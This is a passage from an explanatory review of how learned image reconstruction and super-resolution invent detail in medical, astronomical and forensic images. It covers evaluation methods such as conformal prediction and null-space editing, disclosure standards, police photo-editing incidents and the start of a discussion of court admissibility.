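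For MRI, Kc and colleagues reused Bhadra and colleagues' U-Net and scans of children. They used one image to set the threshold and four for testing. The flagged patches mostly overlapped with the regions in the hallucination maps, but both methods missed an area where the grey matter had become too thick. The maps also missed that a sulcus had disappeared from a U-Net image. The patch method missed damage to the fornices, two bundles of nerve fibres deep in the brain, in an image made with a hand-designed prior.

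PSNR and SSIM ranked the MRI methods in nearly the same order as the patch method, so the test does not show that whole-image scores are useless for comparing methods. Kc and colleagues argue more convincingly that SSIM does not reveal local errors, since it differed by only about 0.03 between the full scan and the U-Net. The Hellinger distance did worse, ranking the full scan last of the five, but with only four images, the differences in that distance were about as large as the variation between images.

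The last test used an advanced unrolled network to reconstruct CT scans taken from only 36 angles. The software flagged nothing at a threshold of 0.33. With a threshold of 0.5 and smaller patches, it flagged several regions, where the medical officer confirmed distorted bowel, false dark bands and missing boundaries between muscles. Because the count depends so much on the threshold, Kc and colleagues propose plotting the flagged share over a range of thresholds instead of using just one.

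The method needs a more independent test, because the five CT images used to tune it came from the same patient as the test images. The researchers have not yet measured how many hallucinations it misses or how many of its alarms are false. The formula also cannot detect a change that scales the strength of every wave by the same factor. If a noise-free patch contains one lesion on an even background and the network halves the lesion's contrast, the correlation stays at 1 in every ring and the software does not flag the patch.

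### Tests based on a diagnostic task

A small error in an image may change a diagnosis even when a larger one would not. Task-based tests therefore measure how often an observer makes the right decision from an image, such as whether a lesion is present. The usual score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that the observer finds an image with a lesion more suspicious than one without. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

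Researchers who insert lesions themselves know the correct answer for each one. They have to add the lesions before simulating the scan, because a network cannot remove a lesion pasted into the finished image. The lesions should also look real. In a test of *LesionStudio* (2026), a platform for inserting lesions into nuclear medicine scans, a physician found 26 of 30 inserted lesions and 29 real ones but could not reliably tell the two kinds apart (AUC 0.49, confidence interval 0.34 to 0.64). The interval is wide enough that a slight visible difference may remain.

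Human readers are expensive, so researchers often use a model observer, a program that makes the decision in their place. One common type, the channelised Hotelling observer, compares each image with a template calculated for the lesion. *Benchmarking Deep Learning-Based Reconstruction Methods for Photoacoustic Computed Tomography* (2026) uses this type to test images made from sound that tissue emits when it absorbs light. The lesion lies at one of four sites. The program is given the correct site in the easier task and has to pick it in the harder one.

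A lesion detector can also act as the observer. In *Mind the Detail*, Morshuis, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) trained one on fastMRI+, a collection of expert labels for public MRI scans, to test whether reconstruction preserves lesions. They report that existing methods can lose small and rare lesions.

Task-based tests can contradict whole-image scores. In *Assessing the Impact of Deep Neural Network-based Image Denoising*, deeper networks produced images with lower pixel errors and higher SSIM, but a model observer detected signals in them less well. Yu and colleagues found a similar conflict in MRI. They inserted either a short line or a pair of points into artificial brain images, simulated scans at 4.9-fold and 16.4-fold acceleration, and trained a network to distinguish the two shapes. To keep the network close to human ability, they trained it only on kinds of signal that a person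 had identified perfectly. Four trained readers who were not physicians then judged 640 pairs of images, and the network's accuracy was within 0.1 of theirs.

At 16.4-fold acceleration, a U-Net raised the SSIM from 0.59 to 0.81 but did not help the observer with most signal lengths. The AUC was about 40 per cent lower than with a full scan for signals 4 millimetres long, and 10 per cent lower for those 5 millimetres long. At 4.9-fold acceleration, the U-Net helped with these short signals, but the AUC was still about 25 and 5 per cent lower than with the full scan. The comparison probably understates the harm from the higher acceleration, because Yu and colleagues made the signals nearly twice as bright at 16.4-fold as at 4.9-fold.

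Before a hospital relies on a method, human readers should test it too. In a multi-reader, multi-case study, several people interpret many images from each method, and the analysis separates the effect of the method from differences between readers and between patients. Readers can differ widely, and in one study that Yu and colleagues cite, their AUCs ranged from 0.631 to 0.905.

Such evidence is scarce in brain MRI. Of the 263 studies Mai and colleagues reviewed, 57 included a reader assessment, but only 18 of those also recorded a pixel-based score for the same data. They found none with a model observer, but their search terms did not include "model observer", and Yu and colleagues' paper was already public. They counted what the studies reported, so the true numbers may be somewhat higher.

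Task-based tests detect only the errors they are designed to measure. In one of Yu and colleagues' images, the U-Net turned a line into two points, which is the kind of error their test records. A false blood vessel elsewhere in the brain would probably not have affected the score. The photoacoustic test does not count a false lesion outside the four sites. Comparing patches across the whole image can reveal such errors, and a doctor can then judge which matter.

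### What a test set must contain

Suppose a network erases a certain kind of lesion in one case out of 500. A test would need about 1,500 patients with that lesion to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such error. If 1 per cent of patients have the lesion, developers who did not select patients by diagnosis would need about 150,000 scans. Inserting lesions into scans is much cheaper, but it helps only with diseases that the developers have thought of.

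Public collections often lack the relevant diseases. The studies in Mai and colleagues' review used eleven named public datasets, none of them dedicated to recent strokes or brain haemorrhages. About half of the studies that named a dataset used scans of healthy volunteers or samples of the general population. Others used scans of brain tumours, which are usually large and easy to preserve. Even fastMRI+, with 7,570 marked boxes in thirty categories of brain abnormality, has no category for haemorrhage and does not separate recent strokes from old ones.

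A useful test set therefore needs small, faint lesions near the limit of what the scan can record. It also needs healthy patients to reveal invented lesions, and patients and scanners unlike those in the training data. It should include the raw measurements so that researchers can also reconstruct each fast scan without the network.

An average can hide a rare failure even when the test set includes one. Mai and colleagues describe a trial in which two radiologists compared ten-minute brain scans with two-minute scans reconstructed using machine learning. In 65 of 66 pairs, they agreed on the main diagnosis. In the remaining pair, a tiny spot that could have been a recent stroke was harder to see on the fast scan. The fast scan also used thicker slices, so the network may not have been responsible. Developers should publish cases like this along with the average so that readers can look for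 the cause.

### When the reference image is wrong

All these comparisons assume the reference is correct, but a full scan contains noise too. Suppose the true value of a pixel is 100 and the full scan records 104. A network that outputs 100 has an error of 4 against this reference, while one that outputs 104 has an error of 0. Muckley and colleagues acknowledged that such noise affected the fastMRI challenge scores, but the organisers could not agree on a better reference.

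Researchers can reduce the noise in a reference image by averaging repeated scans. *Accelerating Low-field MRI* (2024) scores the same reconstructions of a head-shaped phantom against two references, one averaged over 16 repeats and the other over 256, which is more than a living patient could lie still for. The second reference should have a quarter of the noise of the first, so comparing the two scores shows how much noise in the reference affects them.

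Movement causes a more serious problem, because it can blur the full scan more than the fast one. A network that showed the anatomy correctly would then score worse for differing from the blurred reference. Conventional processing can also create false structure. Mai and colleagues cite evidence that a standard filter for one type of MRI can produce dots that look like tiny haemorrhages. If a network correctly left these dots out, a comparison with the filtered image would count them as missed lesions.

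Simulated patients avoid these problems because researchers know what the image should show, but the simulated anatomy may not be realistic. Yu and colleagues generated their brain images with a diffusion model, and some had visible faults in the skull. With real patients, a later examination or a biopsy can sometimes confirm whether a disputed lesion exists, but doctors have little reason to order one for a faint vessel or a small fold of bowel.

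## Checking an image when the truth is unknown

A radiologist reading a fast scan, or a police examiner with one enhanced frame, has no reference image for comparison. They can check whether the image fits the measurements it was made from, how much the software's outputs vary, and how wrong the software was in earlier cases. Other evidence about the same patient or scene is usually the strongest check.

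### Passing the image back through the forward model

The simplest check is for data consistency. Software applies the forward model to the output image and compares the result with the real measurements. If the two-pixel sensor recorded an average of 20, with noise below 1, an output of (10, 50) fails because its average is 30. An output of (0, 40) passes because its average is 20, even if the scene's true values were different.

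A small false detail can conflict with the measurements and still pass a check of the total mismatch. Suppose there are 4,096 measurements, each with noise of standard deviation 1. For the true image, the squared mismatches add up to about 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90. A false detail that shifts 16 measurements by 2 each adds only 64 on average, too little to notice. But among those 16 alone, the sum rises from about 16 to about 80, which noise would almost never cause. In super-resolution, where each measurement covers a small part of the picture, examiners should therefore map the mismatches as well as add them up. A map is less useful in MRI because each measurement depends on the whole image.

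The check also depends on an accurate forward model. Suppose the sensor really gives the left pixel a weight of 0.6 and the right one 0.4, but the software assumes equal weights. A scene of (10, 30) then produces a reading of 18. The true image fails the test because its average is 20, while a false image of (9, 27) passes because its average is 18. Shangguan and Goyal (2026), in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling with Uncertain Forward Models*, warn that such errors end up in the reconstruction. Their method gives less weight to mismatches that an error in the forward model could explain, and it improved results in six imaging problems, including CT and MRI. Using the same weighting in a consistency test would make the test less strict, so more false details could pass.

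Even with a perfect forward model, the test cannot detect false content in the null space. Kim and colleagues create such content on purpose by changing the meaning of an image as much as they can while keeping the image realistic and consistent with the measurements. Jin and colleagues report the mismatch with the measurements only as background and ask people to compare the outputs with the true images.

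### Drawing many images and mapping the differences

Many images can pass the consistency test, so a natural next step is to draw several by posterior sampling and map where they differ. A radiologist has good reason to doubt a spot that appears in half of them, though even a spot that appears in all of them may be false.

The two-pixel sensor shows why. Let d be the right pixel minus the left, and suppose that d has a bell-shaped distribution with standard deviation τ in the training images. If the instrument registers d with sensitivity a and noise of standard deviation σ, the variance of d among the samples is

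1 / (1/τ² + a²/σ²)

The true value of d does not appear in this formula, so the variance is the same whether the prior is right or wrong. When a is 0, the variance is τ², the variance of d in the training images. If d averaged 20 in training with a standard deviation of 2, every sample for a reading of 20 will be close to (10, 30), and the map will show little uncertainty. It will show the same low uncertainty if the scene was (30, 10), where the true d is −20, which is 20 standard deviations from the training average.

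Wang and Bouman (2026), in *When the Prior Is Wrong*, describe what may be a real case. They trained a diffusion model on simulated black holes and used it to reconstruct M87 from the 2017 telescope data. The images fitted the data reasonably well. They then trained a second model on the same simulations with a compact bright patch added at strengths from 0 to 1, and estimated the patch's strength from the telescope data. The new images showed a patch south-west of the ring on all four observing days, although the first model's images had not. Its average strength was higher than in 89 to 97 per cent of 64 simulated observations without an added patch.

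The patch could be material flowing out in a jet, but the evidence is not conclusive. Even on the two days when it was strongest, 2 of the 64 simulated observations without a patch scored higher. The four days are also not independent, since the same telescopes observed the same object within a week. Wang and Bouman note that other errors in the prior could also explain the mismatch. When they tested for an elongated ring instead, the result was inconclusive because the telescopes are barely sensitive to that difference.

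In some problems, variance does give a warning. The diffusion model in *Active Diffusion-Based Inference for Ill-Posed Inverse Problems under Incomplete Priors* (2026) estimates physical parameters, and its estimates spread out when the true values lie outside the training range. This spread can occur when the measurements look unlike any in training. But a detail in the null space does not change the measurements, so it cannot trigger this warning.

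The samples may also have the wrong spread even when the prior is right. Partway through a run, a diffusion sampler has a noisy image that could turn into many clean ones. Comparing all of them with the measurements would take too long, so a popular method called Diffusion Posterior Sampling (DPS) uses only their average. If 1 per cent of patients have a lesion with a contrast of 100, that average can be a contrast of 1, which no patient has. *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?* (Burns and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) compared such shortcuts with a more exact calculation based on a finite set of training images. The shortcuts made the spread too wide or too narrow at intermediate steps and gave some possible images the wrong weight. They also produced images that the measurements or the prior should have ruled out. This could happen even with a linear forward model and ordinary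 noise, if the training images fell into distinct groups.

Finding a rare possibility takes many samples. If a lesion has a 1 per cent probability given the measurements, ten samples have only about a 10 per cent chance of including it. Raising that chance to 95 per cent takes about 300 samples. In one test reported in *CHEM*, DPS took 82 seconds per image, so 300 images would take nearly seven hours.

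A map of each pixel's standard deviation can also be hard to interpret. Suppose a vessel with a brightness of 100 lies on pixel A in half of the samples and on neighbouring pixel B in the other half. Every sample contains the vessel, but each pixel has a standard deviation of 50. The map would be identical if half of the samples had a vessel covering both pixels and the rest had none. *Evaluating structural uncertainty in accelerated MRI* (2025) criticises pixel-by-pixel variance because it does not represent connected structures. A radiologist should therefore look at the samples as well as the map.

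Some evidence from MRI supports uncertainty maps. *Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction* (2026) tested a method that estimates a range for each pixel instead of drawing samples. At fourfold acceleration, the method's maps resembled the true errors in a healthy brain and three abnormal ones, and areas of high uncertainty coincided with the lesions. A second method's maps did not match the errors. The comparison was visual and covered only a few cases, and it does not show that a map would reveal a lesion the scan had failed to record.

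### Calibrating the error on known cases

Conformal prediction uses the software's errors on known cases to set an interval for a new one. Suppose a hospital has both fast and full scans of 19 patients whose images were not used for training. Staff measure how far the brightness of some region in each fast image is from its value in the full scan, and sort the 19 errors by size. For an interval that should be wrong at most a fraction α of the time, they take the error with rank

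k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

where n is the number of known cases and the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 19 and α = 0.1, k is 18. If the 18th smallest error is 12 and the next patient's image shows a brightness of 100, the interval runs from 88 to 112.

The method works because the new patient's error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in a ranking of all 20 patients. It exceeds the 18th smallest of the known errors only if it takes one of the top two places, and the probability of that is 2/20, or 10 per cent. This reasoning requires the new patient to be exchangeable with the others, meaning that the order of the patients doesn't affect the probabilities. A new scanner or a different group of patients can break this condition. But the reasoning does not require good software. Wen, Ahmad and Schniter (2025) point out in *Minimax Multi-Target Conformal Prediction with Applications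 to Imaging Inverse Problems* that the guarantee still holds with a worse sampler, although the intervals are wider.

The guarantee holds on average over similar cases, and may fail for the patient being examined. Suppose again that 1 per cent of patients have a lesion in the null space with a contrast of 100, and that the software shows a contrast of 0 for everyone. Among 999 patients whose true contrast is known, about 989 errors are 0 and about 10 are 100. A 95 per cent interval is set by the 950th smallest error, which is 0, so the interval has zero width. It contains the true contrast for 99 per cent of patients, more than the guaranteed 95 per cent, but misses it for every patient with the lesion.

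*Conformal Bounds on Full-Reference Image Quality for Imaging Inverse Problems* (2025) uses conformal prediction to bound scores such as PSNR and SSIM when no reference image exists, and it gives the same warning about these bounds. A good bound on either score would not rule out a small false lesion, because such a lesion hardly changes the score.

Calibration can correct intervals that are too wide as well as too narrow. *Conformalized Generative Bayesian Imaging* (2025) filled in missing parts of handwritten digits, using 100 images for calibration and 100 for testing. The intervals were wider than necessary before calibration, and afterwards they contained the truth almost exactly as often as intended.

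Wen and colleagues also use the intervals to decide when an MRI scan can stop. The scanner collects data in rounds. After each one, software calculates an interval for a result, such as the probability of a disease, and the scan continues until the interval is short enough. The researchers calibrate all the rounds together. A separate guarantee for each round would not be enough, because the scan stops only when the interval is short, and short intervals may be wrong more often.

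### CHEM on galaxies and photographs

The Conformal Hallucination Estimation Metric, which *CHEM* introduced in December 2025, applies this calibration to wavelet coefficients instead of pixels. A false edge or texture often changes a few of these coefficients strongly, so it stands out more clearly from noise. The score for one coefficient is

min(max(|output − truth| − r, 0), 1)

where r is half the width of the calibrated interval. If the output is 0.9, the truth is 0.2 and r is 0.3, the score is 0.4. The researchers set the intervals to contain the truth at least 99 per cent of the time and averaged the scores over coefficients and test images.

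Calculating the score requires the true image, so nobody can calculate it for a single unknown image. A hospital or observatory can use the score beforehand to choose a model. It can also calculate the intervals for a new image, but these show only where errors of a certain size are plausible.

The researchers first tested networks that remove blur from galaxy images. They trained the networks on 10,000 images and tested them on 2,232 others. A U-Net trained to minimise squared error added visible false texture, which CHEM located. Learnlets, a much smaller network based on learned filters, had a similar mean squared error but a much better CHEM score. After a certain point in training, the U-Net's CHEM score got worse even though its training error kept falling. Developers who used squared error alone to decide when to stop training could therefore choose a version that invented more detail.

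The second test used photographs enlarged fourfold. DPS seemed better by average squared error, but some of its images had very poor CHEM scores. The Reconstruct Anything Model, which looked worse by squared error, was among the best by CHEM. In one example, CHEM highlighted places where a network had added a blob and rounded a straight edge.

The photograph test was small, with 200 patches for calibration and 50 for testing. At the 99 per cent level, each interval depends on the second-largest of 200 calibration errors, so a few unusual patches could change it considerably. The 200 patches also came from only 50 photographs, and patches from the same photograph tend to be alike.

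The researchers also compared CHEM with a map of calibrated pixel intervals. In one galaxy image, the interval map spread over 98 per cent of the picture, while CHEM concentrated on about 2 per cent. The two maps agreed far more than chance would predict, but even with the best-matching type of wavelet, they shared only about a quarter of their top 1 per cent of pixels. A concentrated map is easier to inspect but not necessarily more accurate, and the researchers had no independent set of marked hallucinations to test its accuracy.

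*CHEM* also offers a mathematical explanation of why U-Nets make errors. For a scene sampled at t pixels, with m + 1 along each side, it proves that some U-shaped network can keep its largest error below

C₁ω(2/m) + C₂/m + C₃t³ / (LK log(K/L))^(1/t)

Here ω(2/m) is the most that the scene changes over the distance between neighbouring pixels, and L and K grow with the network's depth and number of parameters. The first two terms come from representing a continuous scene with a limited number of pixels, and they are larger for scenes with sharp changes. The third comes from the limited size of the network. A companion theorem proves a lower bound on the error that a network of limited size must make on some scene.

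This explains why no finite U-Net can be accurate for every scene, but not why the errors look like real detail, since the formula also counts blur. The third term is also too large to be a useful guide. For an image of 256 by 256 pixels, multiplying LK by 1,000 would reduce it by only about 0.01 per cent. The proof assumes that similar inputs always have similar correct outputs, and the researchers acknowledge that this fails in ill-posed inverse problems. Network size does not explain their own results either, because Learnlets had about 22,000 parameters and the U-Net had 7.8 million.

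### Editing the image to see what could be hidden

In May 2026, Iagaru and colleagues proposed a test for a particular detail in a particular image. A radiologist might ask whether a cyst is real, or whether the software could have erased one. The test works as follows:

1. The user checks that the output is realistic and consistent with the measurements.
2. The user picks a region and a replacement from another image, such as a cyst or a patch of normal tissue.
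3. Software calculates the change this replacement would make and keeps only its null-space part.
4. Software adds that part to the output and blends the edges.
5. The user judges whether the edited image is still realistic and whether its meaning has changed.

Suppose the two-pixel software outputs (10, 30) and an examiner doubts the bright right pixel. Darkening it to 10 would change the image by (0, −20). The null-space part of that change, which does not affect the reading, is (10, −10), and adding it to the output gives (20, 20). If an evenly lit scene is realistic, the examiner cannot conclude from the reading that there was a bright spot. The examiner might also ask whether the software missed a light covering both pixels. Adding that light would change the image by (20, 20), which has no null-space part, so the edited image is the same as the output. An output consistent with the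 reading could not have missed the light.

Using this approach, Iagaru and colleagues found that a brain scan at eightfold acceleration could hide a pineal cyst but not all of a larger mass. They were unsure whether the altered remnant of the mass could pass as realistic anatomy. If it could, a radiologist might still overlook the mass. They could also add or remove blood vessels, so a vessel in the output could be false.

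They also replaced the central ventricle, a fluid-filled space in the brain, in 2,000 scans, and analysed 1,686 of the results. Each original and its edited version had nearly the same measurements. The U-Net usually produced a ventricle that matched neither version, so its output can be wrong whichever one is true.

The satellite tests used sharpened Sentinel-2 images. In one test, the researchers edited some buildings to look in poor condition instead of good, and the image still looked realistic. The original pixels alone therefore cannot show whether the buildings are in good condition. In the other, they tried to erase a group of houses but only blurred them. The houses had left a clear trace in the measurements, so any method consistent with those measurements would show a similar structure there.

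For satellite images, Iagaru and colleagues also automated the search for alternatives. They cut 179 pairs of sharp and coarse images into more than 160,000 small patches, then looked for the two most different sharp patches that matched each coarse one. One result put farmland in the middle of a forest, which is unlikely but consistent with the satellite's measurements. If the search finds no alternative, one may still exist outside the collection.

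The editing test can show that two versions are possible, but not which is more probable. It also covers only the details someone thinks to edit, and its result depends on that person's judgement of what looks realistic.

The test's main practical limit is that the user must know the forward model, which must also be linear. That rules out most surveillance footage, because examiners rarely know exactly how a camera blurred a face, and cameras often sharpen, brighten and compress the picture in nonlinear ways. The physics of hospital scanners is usually better known, but a radiologist cannot run the test if the scanner does not export its raw data.

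### Checking other images of the same patient or scene

A radiologist can start by checking whether a lesion also appears in the neighbouring slices. A lesion 10 millimetres wide should appear in at least two slices that are 4 millimetres thick, while one 3 millimetres wide may appear in only one. Absence from the next slice is therefore a strong reason to doubt a large lesion, but not a small one. Neighbouring slices are also weaker evidence if the network processed them together, because it may have added the same false detail to both.

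Other sequences provide more independent evidence, because the scanner measures the tissue again with different settings. In the Deep Resolve Boost study, comparison with other sequences showed that the temporal-lobe signals were false. But some real lesions are visible in only one type of image, so a finding that is missing from another type may still be real. The same kind of error may also recur across sequences if the hospital accelerated them all in the same way.

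A repeat scan should therefore use a different method. If the same lines are missing and the same network reconstructs the image, the null space and the prior are unchanged, so a false detail may return. A full scan of the doubtful area, reconstructed without a learned prior, is a much better test. The patient has to lie still for longer, but the radiologist may need the full scan for only one sequence.

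A police examiner usually cannot record the scene again, so the original video file is the best substitute. The examiner should study the unprocessed frames before looking at the enhanced picture, because an invented detail is hard to ignore after seeing it. A real scar should move with the face from frame to frame, while one added by the software may flicker or change shape. Frames several seconds apart are more useful than consecutive ones, because video compression often copies parts of one frame, including its errors, into the next. Footage from a second camera is even more useful. If a scar appears only in the enhanced version of a single frame, the examiner has no good reason to treat it as part of the person's face.

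## Disclosing what the software supplied

A radiologist can ask for another sequence, and a police examiner can go back to the original frames, only if they know that a network has processed the image. Ideally they would also know which parts came from the prior. Software with a known linear forward model could save the measured part of an image separately from the null-space part, which the measurements don't determine. The null-space part would show where the prior had added detail and how much, but not whether that detail was wrong.

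Without such a split, a recipient needs the original data and enough information to repeat the processing, including the program's version and settings. The version matters because a company can retrain a network without changing the product's name. The settings matter because they can vary without the reader's knowledge. GE HealthCare's CT network, for example, has low, medium and high strengths that a hospital can build into its scan protocols, so a radiologist may not know which one produced a given image. The recipient also needs any random numbers the program started from, since the output can change with them, as *When AI Invents the Pixels* in Criminal Legal News warns.

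The order of the steps can determine whether a false detail appears. A denoiser that runs first may erase a faint speck on a cheek. If the enlarging program runs first, it may turn the speck into a scar, which the denoiser then keeps.

### Forensic processing logs

The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), a US body, writes guidance for forensic examiners. Its *Image Processing Guidelines* allow any change to an image if the examiner preserves the original, works on a copy and presents the result as a processed image. The examiner must also document the steps well enough for someone with similar training to understand them and extract comparable information. A glossary from NIST, the US standards agency, calls such a record an image processing log.

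These rules are broad enough to cover super-resolution by neural networks, but SWGDE wrote them for older methods. The guidelines discuss brightness, contrast, filters and the removal of known blurs, and do not mention neural networks. In mid-2026, SWGDE's *Current Documents* list still dated them February 2016. The only title on the list that mentioned artificial intelligence was a 2021 overview of trends in video analysis.

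A short log is enough for an older method but not for a network. Bicubic enlargement calculates each new pixel from 16 recorded neighbours, so an examiner who reads "bicubic, 200 per cent" can get a similar picture from almost any program. A network's output also depends on millions of numbers learned from other people's photographs, so the examiner needs that exact network to repeat the result. SWGDE's *Fundamentals of Resizing Imagery and Considerations for Legal Proceedings* (2022) warns that it can be hard to identify and replicate what machine-learning methods did. It advises caution and tells examiners to have the images from before and after processing available.

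If a laboratory's records included the network, the settings and the random numbers, another examiner could usually reproduce the picture. That would not show that a scar in the picture was real, because the program would also reproduce a scar it had fabricated.

Older guidance also made the amount of documentation depend on the image's purpose. *Best Practices for Documenting Image Enhancement* (2005), by an earlier US working group on imaging, separated images that only show what a camera recorded from images that experts analyse. Examiners had to document each enhancement to an image meant for analysis, while a standard written procedure could be enough for the others. The lighter rule was reasonable for a brightness adjustment, but it is no longer safe because a learned prior could add an invented face to a picture meant only to show a jury the scene.

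British rules also regulate who may do the work. Under the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities statutory code of practice version 2*, a laboratory that enhances images or video needs accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for testing laboratories. Staff can make basic brightness and contrast adjustments to a whole image under lighter rules. Version 2 came into force in October 2025, according to minutes of the Digital Forensics Specialist Group (2026). The code covers "the application of filters or techniques", which would include a super-resolution network.

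The code excludes facial recognition searches and work that helps officers recognise a suspect from a picture. It also excludes routine editing of footage from police systems such as body-worn cameras and drones. A police force could therefore argue that the code doesn't apply when it enhances a face only to find a lead.

If a police report names a suspect but omits the enhancement that led to the name, the defence has no reason to ask for the log. Resch, in *Digital Parallel Construction*, considers such hidden steps more dangerous than an enhanced video that prosecutors show openly. Resch, who writes for a defence-minded readership, says that police increasingly use AI to generate leads. NIST, in *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence tools for Image Processing for Facial Recognition* (2026), says it knows of no research on how often police enhance faces for this purpose.

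The NIST guidance calls for extreme caution and requires examiners to compare any candidate with the original image, not the enhanced one. In one of its examples, a search with the original security-camera image returned the right person with a low score. After software enlarged and sharpened the image, that person no longer appeared among the candidates. One example can't show how often this happens, but the police could have noticed the missing match only by searching with both versions.

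### What a medical image file records

Hospitals store scans in the DICOM format, where each file's header describes the patient, the scanner and the processing. An image is "original" in DICOM if software calculated it from source data, and "derived" if software made it from other images. An image labelled "original" can therefore still depend heavily on a learned prior.

GE's CT network takes the raw X-ray readings and works inside the scanner's reconstruction chain, according to Innolitics' *K183202* (2019), a copy of the FDA's record. Its images are therefore original under DICOM's definition. If a separate program applied a similar network to the finished image, the result would be derived, and its header could describe the change and point to the source image. The fields for pointing to related images are optional (DICOM, 2024), and when the network is inside the scanner, there may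 be no earlier image to point to.

DICOM (2026) requires original images in its enhanced CT format to include the name of the reconstruction algorithm. But the standard defines only two terms, one for filtered back projection and one for iterative methods. Manufacturers can add their own terms, so a header may still identify a network, but to find all its network-reconstructed scans, a hospital would have to know each manufacturer's term. Other DICOM fields can describe a filter as "noise removing", which applies equally to a simple average and a trained network.

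DICOM's *Add Synthetic Data Flag* (2024) introduced an optional field for declaring that some or all of a file's content is artificial instead of "a faithful representation of acquired data". Read literally, this would cover a scan with one invented vessel. However, the proposal contrasts synthetic images with images reconstructed from scanner data, and it mainly addressed files for training and testing software, so a manufacturer could reasonably leave the flag off every network-reconstructed scan. The manufacturer also can't know in advance which scans will contain a false vessel.

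The same document defines a "processing equipment" entry, which can record software that applied an AI model. But the definition covers equipment that turns existing DICOM files into new ones, so it would fit a program that denoises finished images but not a network that starts from raw readings. Two of the most obvious places to record a network therefore don't clearly apply to networks inside a scanner.

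Even a complete header would not let the hospital undo the processing. An entry from the industry association COCIR promotes GE's MRI network for using source data that is lost by the time a DICOM image exists. This helps the reconstruction, but it also means nobody can later make a conventional image from the DICOM file alone. The hospital would have to keep the raw data or save a conventional reconstruction at the time of the scan. The liver CT study made both versions of every scan from the same readings, so the second option is practical at least in CT.

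### Cameras, content credentials and the EU AI Act

The first file a phone saves may already contain learned detail. The phone can combine several exposures, remove noise and sharpen the result before it writes any file. *Fifty Shades of Fake* (2026), published by the forensic software vendor Amped Software, argues that such processing blurs the usual distinction between real and fake. A photograph that came from the phone that supposedly took it, and that nobody has edited since, may still contain texture the sensor never recorded. Preserving the original file does not remove that texture.

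A content credential is a signed record meant to show where a file came from and how it has changed. A camera or editing program attaches the record, and later programs can add to it. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The signature makes changes to the record detectable, but it can't show that the picture is accurate. If a phone signs a photograph after its own neural network has sharpened it, the credential is valid for the sharpened version. A super-resolution program can list its work as an edit, but how much the entry reveals depends on the developer. Websites may remove the record when someone uploads the file.

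Amped Software's *How Does the AI Act Impact Image and Video Forensics* (2024) summarises the marking rule in the EU's AI Act as a duty to label AI-generated or manipulated content and make it detectable. Under Article 50, companies that provide image generators must mark the output in a machine-readable form. This duty has applied to new systems since August 2026, and an amendment that year gave systems already on the market a few more months.

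Article 50 exempts tools that assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the input or its meaning. This exception is hard to apply to super-resolution because the same program can fall on either side of it. A face restorer may only smooth the skin in a fairly sharp portrait, but it invents a person when given a face of 16 by 16 pixels. A developer who judges the program by its typical use could therefore leave the mark off in the cases where a viewer most needs it. Article 50 also exempts systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crimes, so the Act may not help with police images at all. It is also doubtful whether a scanner that reconstructs an image from a patient's own measurements "generates" it in the sense of Article 50.

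### The Vancouver seizure photograph

On 24 June 2026 the Vancouver Police Department posted a photograph of drugs and cash that officers had seized near a transit station, along with a statement about nine arrests, 114 grams of drugs and $3,000 in cash. According to CTV News' *Vancouver police explain made with AI image of seized drugs cash*, the version on X had a "made with AI" label, but the one on Facebook did not. The police said they had used software to remove the names of the accused, but the picture also appeared to show $50 bills with the number 20 on them.

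The police explanation may have been true but incomplete. An image generator asked to remove a name may redraw the rest of the picture too. A log entry of "names removed" would then record the user's request rather than everything the software changed. Subtracting the edited picture from the original would show those changes. After an ordinary redaction, every pixel outside the covered names should be unchanged, apart from small compression errors. In this picture, the subtraction would presumably have shown clear changes to the banknotes.

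The department replaced the picture with the original, cropped to leave out the names, which would have been enough from the start. Saleem (2026), in *Vancouver Police Just Swapped Their AI-Edited Drug Bust Photos For New Ones*, reports that doubts continued after the change and quotes a user who asked whether the new photograph was the "real" one. The original would probably have been more convincing if the police had published it first.

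Police elsewhere made similar mistakes with evidence they showed the public. In Westbrook, Maine, officers used an app to add their logo to a photograph of seized drugs, and the app turned the writing on the packaging into gibberish. They apologised and said they had not realised the app would alter the image so much, according to The Maine Wire (2025). In September 2026, police in Auckland posted a photograph of a recovered Fender bass worth $4,299. A staff member had used AI because the instrument looked too blurry, and the software added the logo of Squier, Fender's budget brand, according to News Wire's *Police used AI to alter a Facebook photo of a stolen guitar* (2026). Commenters thought the police had overvalued a $600 guitar.

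In all three cases, the public caught the error because the picture conflicted with something they could check, such as the value of a banknote or the name of a guitar. Errors without such a conflict would rarely reach the news, so these cases can't show how often police post altered pictures without noticing. They do show that the person running the software may not know what to disclose.

### A label or the original

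A general label can make viewers more cautious without making them more accurate. Suppose viewers believe 80 per cent of both the true and the false details in a set of enhanced images. If a label lowers both rates to 50 per cent, they reject more false details but also more true ones, and are no better at telling the two apart. An experiment on labels should therefore measure belief in true and false details separately, and the same test would suit uncertainty maps.

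The original lets viewers judge each detail. If a face covers only a few pixels in the original, they can see that the camera could not have recorded the eyelashes in the enhanced version. They still can't tell whether the eyelashes are wrong, but they know not to rely on them. In Vancouver, the original, unlike the label on X, could have shown viewers which numbers were really on the banknotes.

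Labels take up little space and can stay with a picture when people share it. A note in the text of a post is lost when someone takes a screenshot of the picture. Police who publish an enhanced face should therefore put it in the same image file as the original, at the same size, with the word "enhanced" printed across the altered version.

MRI needs a different kind of original because radiologists can't interpret raw k-space data by eye. The closest equivalent is a conventional reconstruction from the same fast scan. It may be too noisy for diagnosis, but the radiologist would be able to see from the grain which areas are unreliable. Hospitals could save this version automatically and let radiologists open it when they doubt a finding.

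## Whether courts should accept enhanced images as evidence

Even when a party discloses exactly how it enhanced an image, a judge has to decide whether the jury may see it. Suppose a bystander films a shooting from across the street. The victim has something dark in his hand, but it covers only a few pixels. The defendant says it was a gun, and the prosecution says it was a phone. A super-resolution program turns the dark patch into a sharp image of a pistol, and the defence wants to play the enhanced video at trial.

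### The tests an image has to pass

A US judge could apply four tests to the sharpened video. The rule numbers below come from the Federal Rules of Evidence, which most states follow closely.

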